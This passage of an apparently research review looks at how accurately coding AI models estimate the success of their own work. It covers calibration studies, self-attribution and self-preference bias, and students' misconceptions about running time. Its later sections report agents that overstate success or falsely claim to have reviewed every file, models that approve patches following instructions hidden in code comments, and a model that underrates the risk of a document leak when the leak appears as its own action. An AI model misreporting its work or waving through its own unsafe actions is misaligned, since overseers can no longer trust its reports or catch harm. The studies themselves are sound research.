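The models were also more likely to overrate failed changes than to underrate successful ones. Across all models and methods, 62% of the estimates for failed changes were 70% or higher, while 11% of the estimates for successful changes were below 30%.

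All three models' estimates separated successes from failures slightly better before the attempt than after it, but the differences are not statistically significant. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the 95% confidence interval was 0.50 to 0.75 before the attempt and 0.46 to 0.70 after it. Gemini 3 Pro had only 22 successes and Claude Opus 4.5 only 27, so a small real difference would be hard to detect.

Kaddour and colleagues suggest that plausible code distracts the reviewer from how difficult the task is. One task was to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser. Before the attempt, the agent estimated a 45% chance of success, noting that the solver might not know the exact name of an internal setting. After reading the finished code, the reviewing agent judged the logic sound and estimated 82%, but the change failed. Their explanation is believable, but one example cannot show that it accounts for the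 overall pattern.

Watching the work in progress did not help much either. When Kaddour and colleagues had an agent follow Claude Opus 4.5's attempts, its average estimate of the chance of success fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three-quarters, but it fell slightly more on the attempts that later succeeded. Barkan and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet models instead became more confident as they worked through a different set of software tasks. Those models were estimating the outcome of their own work, whereas Kaddour and colleagues' agent was an outside observer told to look for signs of confusion. In both studies, the late change in confidence was a poor guide to the result.

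These agents had a near-chance AUROC when they reviewed code only by reading it. A programmer could also run the code, which can reveal faults that reading does not, so an agent with working tests might do considerably better.

### Asking for bugs

A reviewer told to find faults may look harder than one asked whether the code is correct. Kaddour and colleagues therefore told some reviewing agents to search for bugs, missed cases and gaps before estimating the chance of success. The share of failed changes given a 70% or higher chance of success fell from 72% to 45%, and the cost per review rose from $0.23 to $0.52.

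In one case, the task was to make a library catalogue return a new kind of book identifier. The ordinary reviewer saw a plausible one-line addition to a list of fields and gave it an 85% chance of being correct. The agent looking for bugs traced the data further and noticed that another function would still leave the identifier out of the result. It gave the change a 25% chance, and the change did fail.

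The prompt should work that way, but it could also lower the estimates without finding any real faults. If the success rate is low and the prompt takes 12 points off every estimate, the average estimate moves closer to that rate and calibration improves, but the reviewer learns nothing about which changes are broken.

This seems to be what happened with GPT-5.2-Codex. The prompt lowered its estimates by 12 points on failed changes and 11 on successful ones. It lowered Gemini 3 Pro's estimates by 18 and 5 points, and Claude Opus 4.5's by 16 and 8. The prompt may therefore have helped those two models find real faults, although neither difference is statistically significant.

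A prompt that only lowers estimates can make them less accurate on easier work. If 90% of a model's changes succeed and its average estimate is 85%, lowering the estimates by 12 points widens the gap from 5 points to 17. The benefit in this study depended partly on how often the models failed.

User complaints can have the same effect as the bug-finding prompt had on GPT-5.2-Codex. *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (Bui, 2026) tested five Gemini models and found that a complaint with no details lowered an agent's confidence about equally whether its work was correct or incorrect. Bui then had agents, before they read the complaint, write down their main claims, the evidence for each and their confidence in it. In one code review test, this reduced the rate at which Gemini 4.0 Argon gave up correct work from 8.9% to zero.

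Bui also tried a version with no complaint, in which the agent drafts an answer, lists the claims that must hold for it to be right, and rechecks the least certain ones before submitting. It revises the draft only if it finds a definite error. This improved both the answers and the confidence estimates for all five models. It would plausibly work better than a general request for scepticism, since the agent gathers new evidence about a particular weak point.

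### Correcting the estimates with past results

For GPT-5.2-Codex, applying Platt scaling, a simple recalibration method, to the ordinary reviewer's estimates reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the bug-finding prompt.

Platt scaling usually starts by converting a stated probability p into its log-odds, z = ln(p/(1 − p)). The corrected probability is 1/(1 + e^−(az + b)), where a and b are fitted to past estimates with known outcomes. If a is 1 and b is −1.61, a stated 50% becomes 17%, a stated 73% becomes 35%, and a stated 90% becomes 64%.

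A user can't tell from a stated confidence of 73% alone whether to correct it down to 35% or up to 90%, so a and b have to be estimated from actual outcomes on similar tasks. If the same model also states 73% on easy problems that it solves nine times in ten, the correction above would turn a slight underestimate into a very large one.

Spiess and colleagues found that a confidence correction fitted to one set of short functions worked nearly as well on another. But when they fitted the correction to line completions and applied it to functions, the expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.08 to 0.54. They also found that recalibration could require more than 64 known outcomes before it helped at all, and that the results kept improving with hundreds. A new model needs a fresh set of known outcomes, because its success rate and the way it states confidence may both be different.

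If the original estimates don't distinguish working programs from failing ones, the best value of a is zero, and every corrected estimate equals the average success rate. Spiess and colleagues call this "bucket collapse", and it produces an ECE close to zero. With an AUROC of 0.58, GPT-5.2-Codex's corrected estimates probably came close to this, with most of them near 35%. That is still more accurate than 73%. Someone deciding whether to pay for a human review would want to know that about two in three changes fail, even without knowing which.

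Training can teach a model to correct its own confidence estimates. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) reports that training the small model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the real outcomes of its actions reduced its expected calibration error (ECE) by about 0.30. The model barely improved at telling which tasks it would solve. However, its most confident early steps became 8 to 12 percentage points more likely to succeed, so the training did slightly more than lower its estimates overall.

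### Self-scores from models released in 2026

*AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) mainly studied whether agents can estimate and control how long they work, but it also had them grade their results. The agents had to rebuild existing programs from scratch, using only the compiled program and its documentation. Each agent gave itself a score from 0 to 100, which the researchers compared with the share of hidden tests its program passed. The score therefore estimates the program's quality rather than the probability of complete success.

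Programs written by Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 passed 65% and 61% of the tests on average, and both models overrated their work by about 20 points. Their self-scores had little connection with how well each program did. GPT-5.6 Sol also overrated its work, and gave scores in the mid-90s to several programs that passed fewer than half the tests. Claude Opus 5 usually underrated its work, typically by more than 10 points. It gave 86 to two programs that scored 99.5% and 96.7%.

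Claude Opus 5 passed 96.8% of the tests, so it had almost no room to overrate itself. Its self-ratings are therefore weak evidence that it had become modest, or that the newest models were overcoming their overconfidence. A model that always answered 85 would overrate itself by 20 points with Opus 4.8's results and underrate itself by 12 with Opus 5's. The questions also differed. Opus 4.8 had to give a score at the end of the task, estimated from its "own sense of effort", which might suggest a grade for trying hard, while Opus 5 was asked afterwards how well it had done.

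A harder task was to rebuild php-src, the software that runs programs written in PHP. Both models judged that the attempt had gone poorly and lowered their self-scores to about 70, but the true scores were 7% and 14.5%.

*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol answered 123 factual questions with an average stated confidence of 98.5% and got 82.9% right. Its confidence was at least 90% on every answer, so a user had little basis for deciding which to check. Claude Fable 5 varied its confidence more. Over 123 answers it averaged about 92% and got 89% right, and it was right more often when its confidence was above 90% than when it was in the 80s. This is much better calibration than Kaddour and colleagues found for any of their three models before recalibration, but answering factual questions is quite different from writing programs.

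On difficult programming tasks, the newest models still fail more often than they succeed. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), which uses tasks written by experts for unfamiliar software, 26.6% of Claude Opus 5.5's runs and 23.4% of GPT-6 Astra's earned full marks. GPT-6 Astra earned full marks at least once on 36 tasks, but in all five runs on only 15 of them. The benchmark did not record how models scored their own work. Still, a one-in-four chance of full marks is a reasonable starting estimate for similar tasks, regardless of what the model claims about a particular result.

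### When the model just says "done"

Few users ask a model for a percentage confidence in its code. They usually read a closing message that describes the work as finished, which implies confidence without giving a number.

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) catalogues false claims in coding agents' work reports. Of these claims, 235 (69%) overstate success. In one case, an agent passed 225 tests, uploaded its work and reported "Done", but it had put the code in a different place from the one the user's request referred to. In 71 cases, the agent said the program would handle a condition that it didn't. These cases are the most worrying for algorithms, because an algorithm that fails under even one condition is incorrect.

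Models' admissions of failure seem to be more trustworthy than their claims of success. In *AgentSWE* (2026), coding agents built or improved other agents and then described the results. The records contradicted nine of their final reports, all of which claimed the work was complete, but none of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure.

Models can also misreport what they checked. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues asked twelve models to review sets of files, including a collection of mathematical proofs. In 68% of runs, the agent did not open every file. In 80% of those runs, it claimed to have read everything or didn't mention that it had skipped files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file.

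### How far this carries over to new algorithms

Almost all of these results come from ordinary software tasks that someone had already solved, and a set of tests decided whether the code worked. A new algorithm may have no reference solution, and it has to be correct on every allowed input. The model may also have seen thousands of bug repairs in training but nothing quite like the new problem.

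The closest evidence comes from mathematics. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of proving or disproving. The conjectures were in geometric analysis, a field that uses differential equations to study curved shapes. The researchers removed those that were already solved or unclearly stated, which left 87. The model's average estimate of its chance of success was 61.7%, and it resolved nine of the 87 (10.3%) with machine-checked proofs.

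The ECE was 0.513 and the Brier score was 0.351, while predicting 10.3% for every problem would have scored 0.093. However, the AUROC was 0.714, higher than any single estimate achieved in the study of software changes. The model resolved four of the 17 problems to which it gave a probability of at least 75%, and five of the other 70. The AUROC is weak evidence because there were only nine successes. A standard approximation puts its 95% confidence interval at roughly 0.52 to 0.91, and the true uncertainty is larger because some of the nine shared a method of proof.

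The model chose the problems it was most confident about, which probably exaggerated its overconfidence. If its estimates contain random errors, those problems will include many for which its estimate was too high. The gap between confidence and success might be smaller for problems that researchers choose for other reasons. But the same selection happens whenever someone asks a model to suggest a promising research problem and then work on it.

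Models are probably also more overconfident on harder work. In Suvarna and colleagues' tests, all three models lowered their estimates on the harder tasks, but by less than their success rates fell. GPT-5.6 Sol's estimates were 16 points too high on factual questions, and the Ultra version's were 51 points too high on open conjectures. Writing a new algorithm for a hard problem is probably more like resolving an open conjecture than answering a factual question.

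Khaitan and colleagues found that many of the failures occurred because the model treated a plausible first step as most of a proof. It gave its highest estimate, 90%, to a problem it reduced to a set of inequalities that it then could not prove. The same mistake should also occur with algorithms, because the running time of a new algorithm can depend on a single lemma, and a model that has done everything except prove that lemma may report that it is nearly certain.

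## Whether models judge their own work more kindly

If a model writes the greedy coin program from an earlier section and later approves it when asked to judge it, any of three effects could explain the approval.

- *Self-preference* means that a model favours its own output over someone else's. It might choose its greedy program over a person's slower program that tries every combination of coins.
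- *Self-attribution bias* means that a model rates the same output higher when the conversation shows it as the model's own. It might give the greedy program 8 out of 10 just after writing it, but 4 out of 10 when a user pastes it into a new conversation.
- A *shared blind spot* means that the same gap in knowledge produces both the mistake and the approval. A model that believes smaller amounts always need fewer coins will write the greedy program and later see nothing wrong with it. It would approve the same program from anyone else.

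These effects need different remedies. A new conversation should remove self-attribution bias, but the model will still have the same false belief about coins.

### The same patch in two conversations

In *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026), Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues tested ten models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1. In the correctness test, a model received a bug report from SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, and the relevant files. It wrote a patch (a change to the existing code) and rated on a ten-point scale how likely the patch was to be correct. The software's own tests then showed whether the patch worked.

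The researchers collected ratings in three settings. In a fresh conversation, a user showed the model the patch without saying who wrote it. In the later-turn setting, the patch appeared as the model's previous reply, and the user asked for a rating. In the same-turn setting, the model wrote the patch and rated it in a single reply. The patch was identical in all three settings, so its style and quality cannot explain any difference in the ratings.

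When GPT-5 rated its own patches in a fresh conversation, its ratings had an AUROC of 0.99, which means it misranked about 1 in 100 pairs of one working and one failed patch. The AUROC fell to 0.92 when it rated the patches in a later turn of the same conversation, and to 0.89, or about 11 misranked pairs in 100, when it rated them in the same turn it wrote them.

Most of the increase in ratings went to patches that failed. Working patches may have gained less partly because their ratings were already near the top of the scale. The ratings of working and failing patches moved closer together, which makes the ratings less useful for deciding which patches to accept.

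GPT-5 recognised nearly all its failed patches in a fresh conversation, so an inability to recognise them cannot explain this drop. Khullar and colleagues cite a similar result from Tsui and colleagues (2025), who found that models corrected mistakes in text from an outside source but left identical mistakes in their own output. Those models also knew enough to fix the mistakes.

The effect can be large enough to change decisions. In another experiment, the researchers hid instructions in code comments for the model to do something unsafe, such as running commands insecurely. They kept only the patches that followed these instructions, then asked the model whether to approve them. In one setting, the model was five times as likely to approve a patch when it appeared in the conversation as the model's own work. In a simulation where a model could email confidential documents to outsiders,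 Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a leak 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh conversation, but 0 when the leak appeared as Claude's own action. Large shifts in the opposite direction were five to ten times less common.

### What sets the bias off

Simply telling a model that it had written a patch had little effect on its rating. Khullar and colleagues showed models the same insecure patches in fresh conversations, attributing them to the model itself, to another model, or to no one. A model's average ratings under these three conditions typically differed by no more than half a point out of ten.

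Placing a patch in the model's own turn was not enough to produce the bias either. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches, its AUROC was 0.99 in both the same-turn and later-turn formats. In this test, the bias appeared only when the model had written the patch and the patch also appeared as its own reply. Khullar and colleagues infer that models recognise their own answers in some way. The GPT-5 result also rules out the simplest alternative, that the fresh-conversation prompt asks for harsher marking, because a harsher prompt should lower the ratings of all patches, including GPT-5's.

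The pattern was less consistent outside code correctness. Some models also rated computer actions as less risky when the conversation presented those actions as their own, even though the models had not chosen them. The size of the effect varied between models, and some showed no bias on some tasks.

Letting Claude Sonnet 4 reason for longer before it rated the security risk of its code did not consistently reduce the bias. The researchers suggest that where the bias did weaken, the long reasoning may have made the conversation look less like one the model would have produced. The experiment covered only one model and one kind of judgement, so it leaves open whether longer reasoning helps in other cases.

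The AUROC of 0.99 also doesn't show how well models review code in general. In Kaddour and colleagues' study, described in the previous section, reviewers also worked in fresh conversations, yet none of the ordinary reviews had an AUROC above 0.58. The tasks in that study needed longer changes across several files, whereas Khullar and colleagues used patches written in one go, for problems that an older, weaker model had failed to solve. Models may also have seen the real fixes for some SWE-bench problems in training, which would make faulty patches easier to spot.

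### Why tests on fixed examples can mislead

Developers often test a reviewer on a fixed set of programs with known faults. This takes little effort and lets them compare several reviewers on the same programs. But if other people or other models wrote the programs, the test leaves out the condition that triggers self-attribution bias.

Suppose a developer asks a model to rate 100 patches written by another system, using the later-turn format. The faulty patches get about 3 out of 10 and the working ones about 8, so the developer decides to accept anything rated 6 or higher. The developer then uses the model to rate patches it has just written. Its working patches still get about 8, but many of its faulty ones get 6 or 7 and are accepted. The original test could not have revealed this problem because it included only another system's patches.

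This error can be large. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.99 when reviewing GPT-5's patches, while GPT-5 scored 0.89 when reviewing its own. A difference in reviewing skill is unlikely to explain the gap, because GPT-5 also scored 0.99 on its own patches when it reviewed them in a fresh conversation.

This is a reason to be cautious about the earlier results on termination, running time and counterexamples, because most of them come from models judging other people's programs. A model might do as well on its own programs if it sees them in a fresh conversation, but those results are probably too optimistic if a user asks "are you sure?" straight after the model has written the program.

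Khullar and colleagues ran fairly simple tests, each with a single patch or action followed by a rating. They did not study long sessions in which an agent makes hundreds of changes, so the bias could be larger or smaller there.

### Swapping the authors

Kaddour and colleagues checked whether self-preference could explain the overconfidence they had found. On 25 of their software tasks, GPT-5.2-Codex and Gemini 3 Pro each estimated the chance that each patch was correct, for both its own patches and the other model's.

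| Reviewer | Author of the patches | Mean estimate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.2-Codex | 74% | 0.55 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | 51% | 0.39 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | 72% | 0.57 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.2-Codex | 91% | 0.55 |

GPT-5.2-Codex rated its own patches 23 points above Gemini 3 Pro's, and Gemini also rated GPT's patches higher, by 19 points. GPT's patches probably were better, since it solved 35% of the full set of 100 tasks and Gemini solved 22%, so the 23-point gap alone doesn't show strong self-preference.

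The two results together give a better estimate of self-preference. Suppose an unbiased reviewer would rate GPT's patches d points above Gemini's. GPT's bias towards its own work is then 23 − d points, and Gemini's is d − 19. The average of the two is 2 points whatever d is, which is too small to distinguish from zero with 25 tasks. If d is 13, the gap between the two models' success rates on the full set, GPT favours its own work by 10 points and Gemini marks its own down by 6. If d is 21, each favours its own work by 2 points.

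The judging model was overconfident in all four combinations. If the 25 tasks were about as hard as the full set, the largest overestimate was 56 points, when Gemini judged GPT's patches. The smallest, 29 points, also came from a model judging another model's work.

Self-attribution bias cannot explain these results either, because the reviewers had no memory of writing the code and saw each patch as something to review. Most of the overconfidence in this study must therefore come from something other than authorship, such as a general tendency to believe plausible code. Authorship matters more when a model rates its code in the same conversation where it wrote it, and self-attribution bias would probably then add to the overconfidence that Kaddour and colleagues measured.

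### Preferring worse work

Early evidence of self-preference came from writing tasks, where no test can settle which answer is right. In *LLM evaluators recognize and favor their own generations* (2024), models scored summaries of articles from one to five and tried to identify the ones they had written. GPT-4 recognised its own summaries much better than two weaker models recognised theirs. Khullar and colleagues say that study showed a link between a model recognising its own text and preferring it.

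However, a model could prefer its own text without recognising it. Khullar and colleagues also cite Wataoka and colleagues (2024), who traced self-preference to familiarity. Judges gave higher scores to text that was predictable to them, and a model's own text usually is. A model could likewise give its own buggy code a higher score because the code is predictable to it.

A judge's preference for its own answer is harmless if that answer is better, so *Mitigating collusive self-preference by redaction* counts the preference as harmful only when the competing answer is better. Even then, the judge may have chosen its own answer because it doesn't know the right one. A fair test would also measure how often the judge accepts wrong answers from other models. If it accepts them as often as its own wrong answers, its errors come from ignorance rather than self-preference.

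A model can make this kind of harmful choice whenever a person has done better work than it has. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, which researches trends in AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

If a model preferred its own output to an employee's better work, the choice alone would not show whether the model favoured the output because it recognised it as its own or because it couldn't see the flaws. A model that doesn't realise a crowded chart is hard to read will make crowded charts and then prefer them to clear ones, whether or not it recognises its own work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an October round of the same project in which Claude Fable 5.1, working from many examples of Epoch's style, made a cluttered chart, while a human designer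 made a simple one.

The tasks were also quite different from judging an algorithm. The five areas of the October round were graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres and research design (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Choosing between two reports is largely a matter of judgement, while a single counterexample can prove an algorithm wrong. Self-preference may therefore do less harm when models judge algorithms, provided that someone looks for a counterexample.

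### What another reviewer can repair

Moving the code to a fresh conversation is the easiest remedy for self-attribution bias. It takes more compute than a follow-up question, because the model has to process the code again instead of reusing its earlier computation. GPT-5's AUROC was 0.99 in a fresh conversation and 0.89 in the same reply, which suggests that the extra compute is usually worthwhile.

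A fresh conversation gives the model no new knowledge. In the October tasks, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their token limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A new copy of GPT-6 Astra might notice the mistake, but would probably accept the finding if it also misjudged how many tokens the models needed.

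Combining two estimates from the same model has a similar limit. Kaddour and colleagues took the lower of the estimates GPT-5.2-Codex gave before and after each attempt. This made the estimates less optimistic and reduced calibration error from 0.42 to 0.32, but it didn't separate working patches from broken ones any better. The AUROC was 0.57, compared with 0.58 for the later estimate alone.

A different model can help as a reviewer if it makes different mistakes. Suppose each of two reviewers approves 30% of faulty programs. If their mistakes are independent, both will approve only 9%, but if they approve exactly the same faulty programs, 30% still get through.

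There is little direct evidence on where real pairs of models fall between 9% and 30%. In the author-swap test, a different reviewer was no better at telling good patches from bad. GPT and Gemini each had an AUROC of 0.55 when reviewing GPT's patches. On Gemini's patches, Gemini had an AUROC of 0.57 and GPT had 0.39. The 0.39 may be due to chance, since only about five or six of Gemini's 25 patches probably worked.

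Kaddour and colleagues also compared the predictions that GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 made before attempting the full set of tasks. All three made the same prediction, success or failure, for 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of these shared predictions were correct.

The models' agreement is weaker evidence that they shared particular blind spots. Gemini's estimates averaged 99%, so nearly all the shared predictions must have been of success. Three models that predict success on almost everything will usually agree, even if each would fail for a different reason. To measure shared blind spots, researchers would need to check whether the models wrongly accept the same faulty programs more often than chance would predict.

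Asking the models to search finished patches for bugs made their agreement more informative. All three then agreed on only 44% of the tasks, and the share of tasks on which they agreed on a wrong verdict fell from about 76% to about 27%. Still, only 38% of their shared verdicts were correct.

Gemini 3 Pro would have been a poor check on GPT-5.2-Codex, because it gave GPT's patches an even higher average estimate than GPT did. Kaddour and colleagues also cite research showing that models prefer output from their own family as well as their own, so a reviewer from another developer is safer.

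Changing the reviewer doesn't help with a mistake that every available model makes. If all their reviews rely on the mistaken assumption that smaller amounts need fewer coins, they may all approve the greedy program. Comparing it with a program that tries every combination would still expose the fault at 6, because that comparison doesn't depend on the models' judgments.

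## Human misconceptions about program cost, compared with the models' errors

A person, instead of a second model, could review a model's algorithm. Human review would help most if people and models made different mistakes. But people also have well-documented misconceptions about running time. Nearly all the evidence comes from students, whom education researchers have tested since the early 2000s.

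### Judging a program by its length

In *The efficiency of algorithms*, Gal-Ezer and Zur (2004) studied how high-school students think about efficiency, using pairs of programs that did the same job but looked different. Some students thought the shorter program must be faster. Others thought two programs with the same statements must take equally long, even if the statements were in a different order.

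In *Visualizing Algorithm Analysis Topics*, Farghally (2016) built a *concept inventory*, a short test whose wrong answers point to particular misconceptions. One question compares two ways of calculating (x^y)^z, translated here from Java.

```python
def one_loop(x, y, z):
    result = 1
    for i in range(y * z):
        result *= x
    return result

def two_loops(x, y, z):
    power = 1
    for i in range(y):
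        power *= x
    result = 1
    for i in range(z):
        result *= power
    return result
```

The first function is shorter, but it performs y × z multiplications, while the second performs y + z. If y and z are both 100, the first performs 10,000 multiplications and the second performs 200.

Farghally gave the inventory to 294 students at two American universities, at the end of a course on data structures and algorithms. Only seven (2.4%) gave answers showing that they believed shorter programs are faster, but 44 (15%) seemed to believe that fewer loops always make a program faster. This second belief was much more common at one university (30 of 72 students) than at the other (14 of 222).

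*Searching for Barriers to Learning Iteration and Runtime in Computer Science* (Shah, Capovilla and Hubwieser, 2015) tested the belief about the order of statements on 110 school students aged 15 to 17. This is a simplified version of the paper's example.

```python
def a():
    n = 100
    for i in range(n):
        print(i)
    n = n + 500

def b():
    n = 100
    n = n + 500
    for i in range(n):
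        print(i)
```

The first function prints 100 lines and the second prints 600. Just under half the students (53) correctly answered that the second takes more steps. Another 32 answered that both take the same number, and 23 of them reasoned that the statements were the same and only their order differed. A few students seemed to think that raising n after the loop would still make the loop run longer. They had misunderstood what the program does, so they were unlikely to judge correctly how many steps it takes.

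### Treating every line as one step

Counting lines is a poor way to estimate a program's running time, because one line can take much longer to run than another. This program makes a list of every combination of first and last names.

```python
names = []
for first in first_names:
    for last in last_names:
        names = names + [first + " " + last]
```

The last line builds a new list each time and copies all the earlier names into it, though it appears only to add one name. With 100 first names and 100 last names, the program copies about 50 million items to produce a list of 10,000. Writing `names.append(...)` instead avoids the copying.

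The example is adapted from *Why is my code slow?* by Dargan, Gilbert-Diamond and colleagues (2025), who studied programs from a second programming course at MIT. They sampled 250 submissions that were mostly correct but exceeded a time limit, and found 753 faults that wasted time. In 101 submissions, the student used a data structure that was slow for the task. Almost a third of these faults involved a list or similar structure where a set would have been faster, as in the duplicate-removal program from the section on time and memory.

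A student who writes a slow program may still understand its running time, since some assignments advised students to write a simple, slow version first. Slow data structures appeared in 90% of the sampled submissions for one assignment, where the teachers had supplied a slow structure as a starting point, and in none of those for another.

Most of the faults (62%) were unnecessary work, such as repeating a calculation or continuing a search after finding the answer. Many faults of this kind leave the worst-case complexity unchanged. For example, a program that checks whether a book contains a spelling mistake should stop at the first one, but it still has to read every word if the book has none.

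Students can also overestimate the cost of a loop. Farghally asked about one like this.

```python
for i in range(n):
    j = 1
    while j <= n:
        print(i * j)
        j = j * 2
```

The inner of the two nested loops doubles j at each step, so it needs only ten passes when n is 1,000. The program therefore takes n log n time and prints 10,000 numbers, rather than the million it would print if it took quadratic time. About a quarter of the students (72 of 294) gave answers that treated loops like the inner one as linear.

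People also have misconceptions about more complex ways of storing data. Shah and colleagues cite work by Danielsiek, Paul and Vahrenhold (2012) on heaps and binary search trees, which organise items so that a program can find some of them quickly.

### Seeing differences that do not exist

It is a mistake to ignore the running time of built-in operations such as list copying, but students can also wrongly assume that a built-in function is always faster than one written by hand. Krishnamurthi, Bahl and colleagues (2022) tested for this assumption in *Problematic and Persistent Post-Secondary Program Performance Preconceptions*, as part of a study of whether students would see differences in speed where there were none.

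Most of the students were about to start at a selective American university and had already done some programming. They compared short program outlines in Racket, a language most of them had used for only about four weeks. For each pair, they chose the more efficient program or answered "equal" or "I don't know". In each pair, either the programs took the same time or nobody could tell which was faster without detailed knowledge of how Racket works, so only "equal" and "I don't know" were reasonable answers.

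Two of the outlines were the same program written in different ways. In Python they would look roughly like this.

```python
# Version A
if len(x) == 0:
    p()
elif len(x) == 1:
    q()
else:
    r()

# Version C
if len(x) == 0:
    p()
else:
    if len(x) == 1:
        q()
    else:
        r()
```

Racket translates its equivalent of version A into version C before running it. A third outline, version B, also explicitly checks that the list isn't empty. Racket makes this check anyway, so the extra line may not add any work. The last two pairs compared handwritten functions with versions that used Racket's built-in functions, for finding the length of a list and adding up its numbers.

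The table shows the answers from summer 2021 and from a later round that autumn, as percentages.

| Pair | Summer: one is faster | Summer: equal | Summer: don't know | Autumn: one is faster | Autumn: equal | Autumn: don't know |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Versions A and B | 89 | 11 | 0 | 52 | 29 | 19 |
| Versions A and C | 35 | 63 | 3 | 13 | 71 | 16 |
| Versions B and C | 77 | 23 | 0 | 61 | 23 | 16 |
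| Handwritten and built-in length | 57 | 23 | 20 | 10 | 58 | 32 |
| Handwritten and built-in sum | 55 | 31 | 14 | 23 | 55 | 23 |

In the summer, at most 31% answered "equal" for any pair except A and C. Even for A and C, 26% thought the shorter version was faster, and 9% chose the longer one. An earlier round in 2020, with 172 students and only two of the pairs, gave similar results.

The summer figures make the class look more confident than it was, because Krishnamurthi and colleagues put these questions only to the 35 of the 60 students who said they knew something about efficiency. The other 25 had in effect already answered "I don't know". The 2020 round had no such filter, and 22% of its students said they had no real opinions about efficiency, but only 7% answered "I don't know" when comparing A and B.

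The belief about built-in functions may also come from experience. More than two-thirds of the students knew some Python, where the built-in `len` reads a stored number and is much faster than counting the items of a long list. They had no good reason to assume the same about Racket.

### Confidence that did not fall

People often believe they understand how something works until they have to explain it. Psychologists call this the *illusion of explanatory depth*. Krishnamurthi and colleagues hoped that exposing the illusion would make students less sure of their answers.

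In 2020 the researchers asked students to explain their choices and to take account of the compiler, which translates a program for the computer and may rearrange it to run faster. When the students compared the same programs again, their answers hardly changed. In 2021 the researchers instead showed students a list of 18 compiler optimisations and asked which ones they knew well. None of the 18 was familiar to 80% of the students. Their answers again changed little, and the share answering "I don't know" about the two length functions fell from 20% to 14%.

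Average confidence rose by 0.11 to 0.20 points on a seven-point scale in four of the five comparisons and stayed the same in the fifth. With only 35 students, increases this small could be due to chance, and the researchers chose not to calculate statistical significance. It is safer to conclude that learning how much they didn't know did not make the students less confident.

After the summer round, the students received a *refutation text*, which states a common belief and explains why it is wrong. One entry rebutted the belief that every line of code takes the same time by noting that an infinite loop fits on one line. Another explained that a built-in function may use faster low-level features but may also run more safety checks.

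Three months later, far fewer students chose a winner. The largest change was for the two length functions, where the share who did so fell from 57% to 10%. The text discussed built-in functions directly, so you would expect this change if the text worked.

However, the students had spent the semester learning big-O analysis, under which every pair is equal. The researchers told them not to use it here, but it could still have influenced them. The autumn round was optional, and the 31 who took part may have been unusually interested in the subject. Some may have been among the 25 whom the researchers had excluded from the summer comparisons. The researchers cannot separate these explanations without a similar group that took the course but never saw the text.

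### Confusing an upper bound with the worst case

The most common misconceptions in Farghally's inventory concerned the language of complexity. The following function looks for an item in a list.

```python
def find(items, target):
    for i in range(len(items)):
        if items[i] == target:
            return i
    return -1
```

In the best case the target comes first and the function makes one comparison, however long the list is. In the worst case the target is last or missing, and the function makes n comparisons. "Best" and "worst" describe which input of a given size you choose, while an upper bound limits how fast the cost can grow, so you can put an upper bound on either case. For example, the best case is O(1), and it is also O(n), though that bound is less informative.

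Farghally asked students whether an algorithm's upper bound is its growth rate in the worst case. The inventory counts "true" as a sign of confusing the two ideas. Of the 294 students, 201 (68%) gave answers that showed this confusion, and 194 (66%) similarly confused lower bounds with best cases.

These figures probably exaggerate the practical problem. Programmers often use "upper bound" as shorthand for the growth rate in the worst case, and they can still analyse a program correctly when they do. Almost half the students (145) gave answers that showed a more worrying mistake, the belief that the best case means a small input, such as a list with one item. This belief could lead someone to call a slow algorithm fast because it finishes quickly on small inputs.

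Teaching may affect how many students confuse upper bounds with worst cases. In one class, where Farghally had added visual explanations, 46% of students did so, compared with 93% in the other three groups combined. The groups were made up of different students in different semesters, so the visual explanations may not account for the whole gap.

### People and models on the same exams and contests

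None of these studies gave its questions to a language model. The closest comparisons between people and models come from university exams and programming contests, where program cost is only part of the task.

Ding, Kyng and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing GPT Performance in a Proof-Based University-Level Course Under Blind Grading*, submitted answers from two 2024 OpenAI models to the take-home exams of an algorithms course at ETH Zurich. Students had two weeks for each exam, which required them to design algorithms, prove them correct and analyse their complexity. For each exercise, a member of the teaching team generated three answers with each model, chose the best and removed obvious giveaways, such as a repetition of the question. The graders did not know that any of the work came from a model.

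| | First exam | Students outscored | Second exam | Students outscored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass mark | 50% | – | 60% | – |
| GPT-4o | 46% | 18% | 56% | 6% |
| o1-preview | 62% | 36% | 92% | 58% |

The first exam had 134 student submissions and the second had 122. GPT-4o narrowly failed both exams, while o1-preview passed both and beat more than half the students on the second. Some students may have used AI themselves, which would make the human scores a less reliable baseline.

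GPT-4o made plausible claims without proper justification in seven of the eight exercises, and o1-preview did so in three. The graders reported spending much longer on confident but false arguments than on correct solutions, because they had to work out how to disprove them. Ding and colleagues did not publish a similar count for the students, so the study compares the models' scores with people's, but not their mistakes.

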